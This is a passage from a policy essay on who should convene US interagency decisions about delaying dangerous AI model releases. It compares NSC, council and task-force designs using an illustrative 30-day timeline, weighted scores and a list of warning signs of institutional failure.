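Under the charter, the convener should make one serious attempt to reach agreement, then send the president the real options rather than hold out for consensus. Destler and Daalder warn that seeking consensus slows decisions and tends to produce the lowest common denominator. In an AI dispute, the result might be a two-day delay that nobody objects to but that does not fix the problem.

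Banning the chair from holding any other post would be simpler than making him step aside from particular disputes, but it would exclude nearly everyone with enough rank to settle them. Under the table's rule, Jay Clayton could remain chair of the present task force, but he would have to hand over any dispute about whether his intelligence agencies should test a model. Michael should not take over such a dispute, because his own department, the Pentagon, also wants to use the models.

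Public reports could help attackers if they described a flaw before the developer fixed it. Counts and dates carry little of that risk. The convener could publish the findings themselves after the fix.

### Thirty days under three designs

Suppose a company submits the water-plant model to the government 30 days before releasing it publicly. The testers find the danger, Commerce and Homeland Security disagree as before, and the president eventually sides with Homeland Security and orders a delay. All the durations in the table are invented and are measured in calendar days from submission.

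| Stage | NSC-led | Council-led | Task-force-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers see the first sign of danger | 12 days (day 12) | 12 days (day 12) | 12 days (day 12) |
| Testers confirm it and write the report | 7 days (day 19) | 7 days (day 19) | 7 days (day 19) |
| Staff clear the papers | 4 days (day 23) | 2 days (day 21) | 1 day (day 20) |
| Working-level committee meets | 4 days (day 27) | 3 days (day 24) | None |
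| Deputies meet | 4 days (day 31) | None | None |
| Cabinet-level officials meet | 3 days (day 34) | 4 days (day 28) | 5 days (day 25) |
| President decides | 2 days (day 36) | 2 days (day 30) | 1 day (day 26) |
| Commerce issues an order | 2 days (day 38) | 2 days (day 32) | 3 days (day 29) |

Under the NSC, the company releases the model while the deputies are still discussing it, and the order arrives eight days late. The council gets a decision from the president on release day, but Commerce needs two more days to act on it. The task force finishes with one day to spare because it skips two levels of review. But it has the fewest people checking the analysis, and its leaders have other jobs. If a foreign crisis kept the chair away for a week, the order would arrive on day 36.

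A late order can still do some good, as when Commerce forced Fable offline after its release. But attackers could use the water-plant model in the meantime, and nobody could recall its weights if the company had published them. The example also assumes that Commerce has the power to stop the release, which is disputed.

Two changes to the charter would let the slower designs finish on time. The first would require testers to warn the convener on day 12, when they first see the danger. Staff could then prepare the options while the testers confirm it, though senior officials would still wait for the full report on day 19. With this change alone, the council would finish on day 27 and the NSC on day 31. The second change would limit the deputies and the cabinet-level officials to two days each. With both changes, the NSC would also finish on day 27 if Commerce's lawyers drafted the order early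 enough to issue it in one day. Without the early warning, the NSC would still be four days late. Some early warnings would be false alarms, so staff should treat them as a reason to prepare and not as a finding.

The length of the window matters more than the choice of convener. Some in the industry wanted to cut the window in the draft of Trump's June order from 90 days to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Even the slow NSC process would finish 52 days before a 90-day window closed, but with a 14-day window the company would release the model before the testers had confirmed the danger.

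If a company releases the model to trusted partners first, as the signed order allows, officials have more time before the public gets access. Developers could also agree in advance to wait another ten days if testers report a serious danger. That would be enough for all three designs in the table, but without a statute a developer could later back out of the agreement.

### Scoring the designs

A designer can also compare conveners by scoring them on the five tests. The scores below are rough judgements from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and a high score for mission conflict means little conflict. The council and the specialist office are both new bodies, the council created by executive order with a protective purpose and the office created by statute. The table excludes a regulator because a regulator's main job would be to restrict releases, not to convene departments.

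The first set of weights suits a president who expects an emergency soon. It gives 45% to access, 15% each to mission conflict, expertise and legal powers, and 10% to durability. The task force's total is therefore 0.45 × 5 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.10 × 1, or 3.40. In the last column, durability counts for 40% and the other weights shrink in proportion, to 30% for access and 10% for each of the remaining three.

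| Design | Access | Mission conflict | Expertise | Legal powers | Durability | Total, durability at 10% | Total, durability at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task force | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.40 | 2.60 |
| NSC | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.15 | 3.10 |
| Specialist office | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| New AI council | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.95 | 2.30 |

The ranking depends on how much weight durability gets. The task force ranks first when durability counts for 10%, ties with the NSC at 20%, and falls to third at 40%, where the NSC ranks first. A president who wants an answer this winter and a senator thinking about 2035 could therefore agree on every score and still prefer different designs.

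The result is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. The task force gets 5 for access because its leaders can reach Trump the same day, but CAISI's warnings have to go through the secretary of commerce first. If that lowered the score to 4, the task force would fall from first to joint last, even with durability weighted at 10%. Its 2 for mission conflict is just as debatable, because it is supposed to both assess the risks of AI and prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

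Adding up scores has three important problems. It lets good access make up for missing legal powers, but a convener with perfect access still can't stop a release if no official has the power to do it. It treats the designs as rivals, when a task force could run the meetings this winter and hand them to the NSC in the spring. It also fails to separate the office from the people in it, since the task force's access would be very different under a chair whom Trump disliked. The designer should therefore set a minimum for each job before adding anything up, and choose the weights before seeing the totals, because it is easy to adjust them afterward until the preferred office wins.

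### Signs that a design is failing

Officials can check for trouble long before a disaster. The limits in this table are suggestions, and the examples all come from 2025 and 2026.

| Sign | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The lead passes between offices | More than one change of lead in a year, or any change without a written handover | David Sacks, Susie Wiles and Jay Clayton each led White House work on AI between March and October 2026 |
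| Officials contradict each other in public | Two senior officials describe different policies in the same week | Kevin Hassett compared AI testing to drug approval, and Wiles distanced the White House from the idea |
| Posts stay empty | A key post has no permanent holder for more than 90 days | CAISI lost two heads between April and July 2026 |
| Deadlines pass | A required product is more than 30 days late with no new date | OSTP missed its September 2025 deadline for rules on dangerous pathogen research |
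| Findings never reach the president | A serious warning appears in a test report but in no memo to him | CAISI's findings seem to have made little difference to the June action against Anthropic |

One warning sign may mean little, since a new president will normally change who leads, and a public disagreement can show that officials are debating a hard question honestly. Several signs within a few months are more worrying, especially if posts are empty and deadlines are missed at the same time, because the office may have too few people to do the work.

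Outsiders can see the first four signs, but they usually can't see whether a warning reached the president. Congress could ask the convener each year how many serious warnings the testers sent and how many went into memos. It should also worry if the convener reports no objections. Departments fought openly over AI in 2026, so a year without a written dissent would probably mean that officials had stopped using the procedure.

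### Does the president matter more than the chart?

Destler has long argued that procedures depend on the president who uses them. In *National Security Advice to U.S. Presidents* (1977), he reviewed three decades of the NSC and concluded that the council reflected the relationships among top officials more than it shaped them. He thought much depended on whether a president liked formal procedure, wanted strong cabinet secretaries and could tolerate open disagreement. He later wrote of the NEC, in a passage Troy quotes, that "process regularity can go only so far" unless the president accepts some discipline.

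Research reported in the NZ Herald also found formal procedures "meaningless" unless they match the way a president manages. Madeleine Albright, a former secretary of state, told the researchers that President Obama's NSC was working the way he wanted. The space council fits this pattern too. It helped shape Kennedy's decision to aim for the Moon but never had as much influence again.

The objection is largely right about the president's own decisions. No charter can make him read a two-page dissent or stop him from settling the matter in a phone call with a friend. But Destler himself wrote, with Daalder, that bad organisation makes bad policy "much more likely", even though good organisation doesn't guarantee good policy.

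The White House Transition Project's *National Economic Council* (2024) offers some evidence for this. It finds that President Clinton's trade and stimulus policies, which went through the NEC, did much better than his health plan, which didn't. But the comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the Senate blocked most of Clinton's 1993 stimulus bill, and reforming health care would probably have been harder than passing a trade agreement under any procedure.

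A stronger reply is that most disputes never reach the president. His habits influence his staff, but he won't decide whether CAISI gets invited to a meeting or how long the deputies take. A charter can settle those questions. It can also create a record that the president received a warning, which gives his advisers a reason to pass it on.

The designer should still fit the charter to the president. Ball told Statecraft that Trump would rather run the government through cabinet officials he knows well than through a large White House staff. Under such a president, the charter could let a dissenting secretary object in person as well as in writing. It could also give the testers a cabinet-level sponsor outside Commerce, perhaps Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has pushed for more oversight of AI.

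Destler also suggested that each president hold a "mid-term system review" once his advisers had settled into their roles. For AI, the reviewers could trace who received each of the last ten serious warnings, when, and what they did with it. The reviewers would learn which clauses of the charter officials had ignored, and the president could enforce those clauses or replace them with ones he would use.
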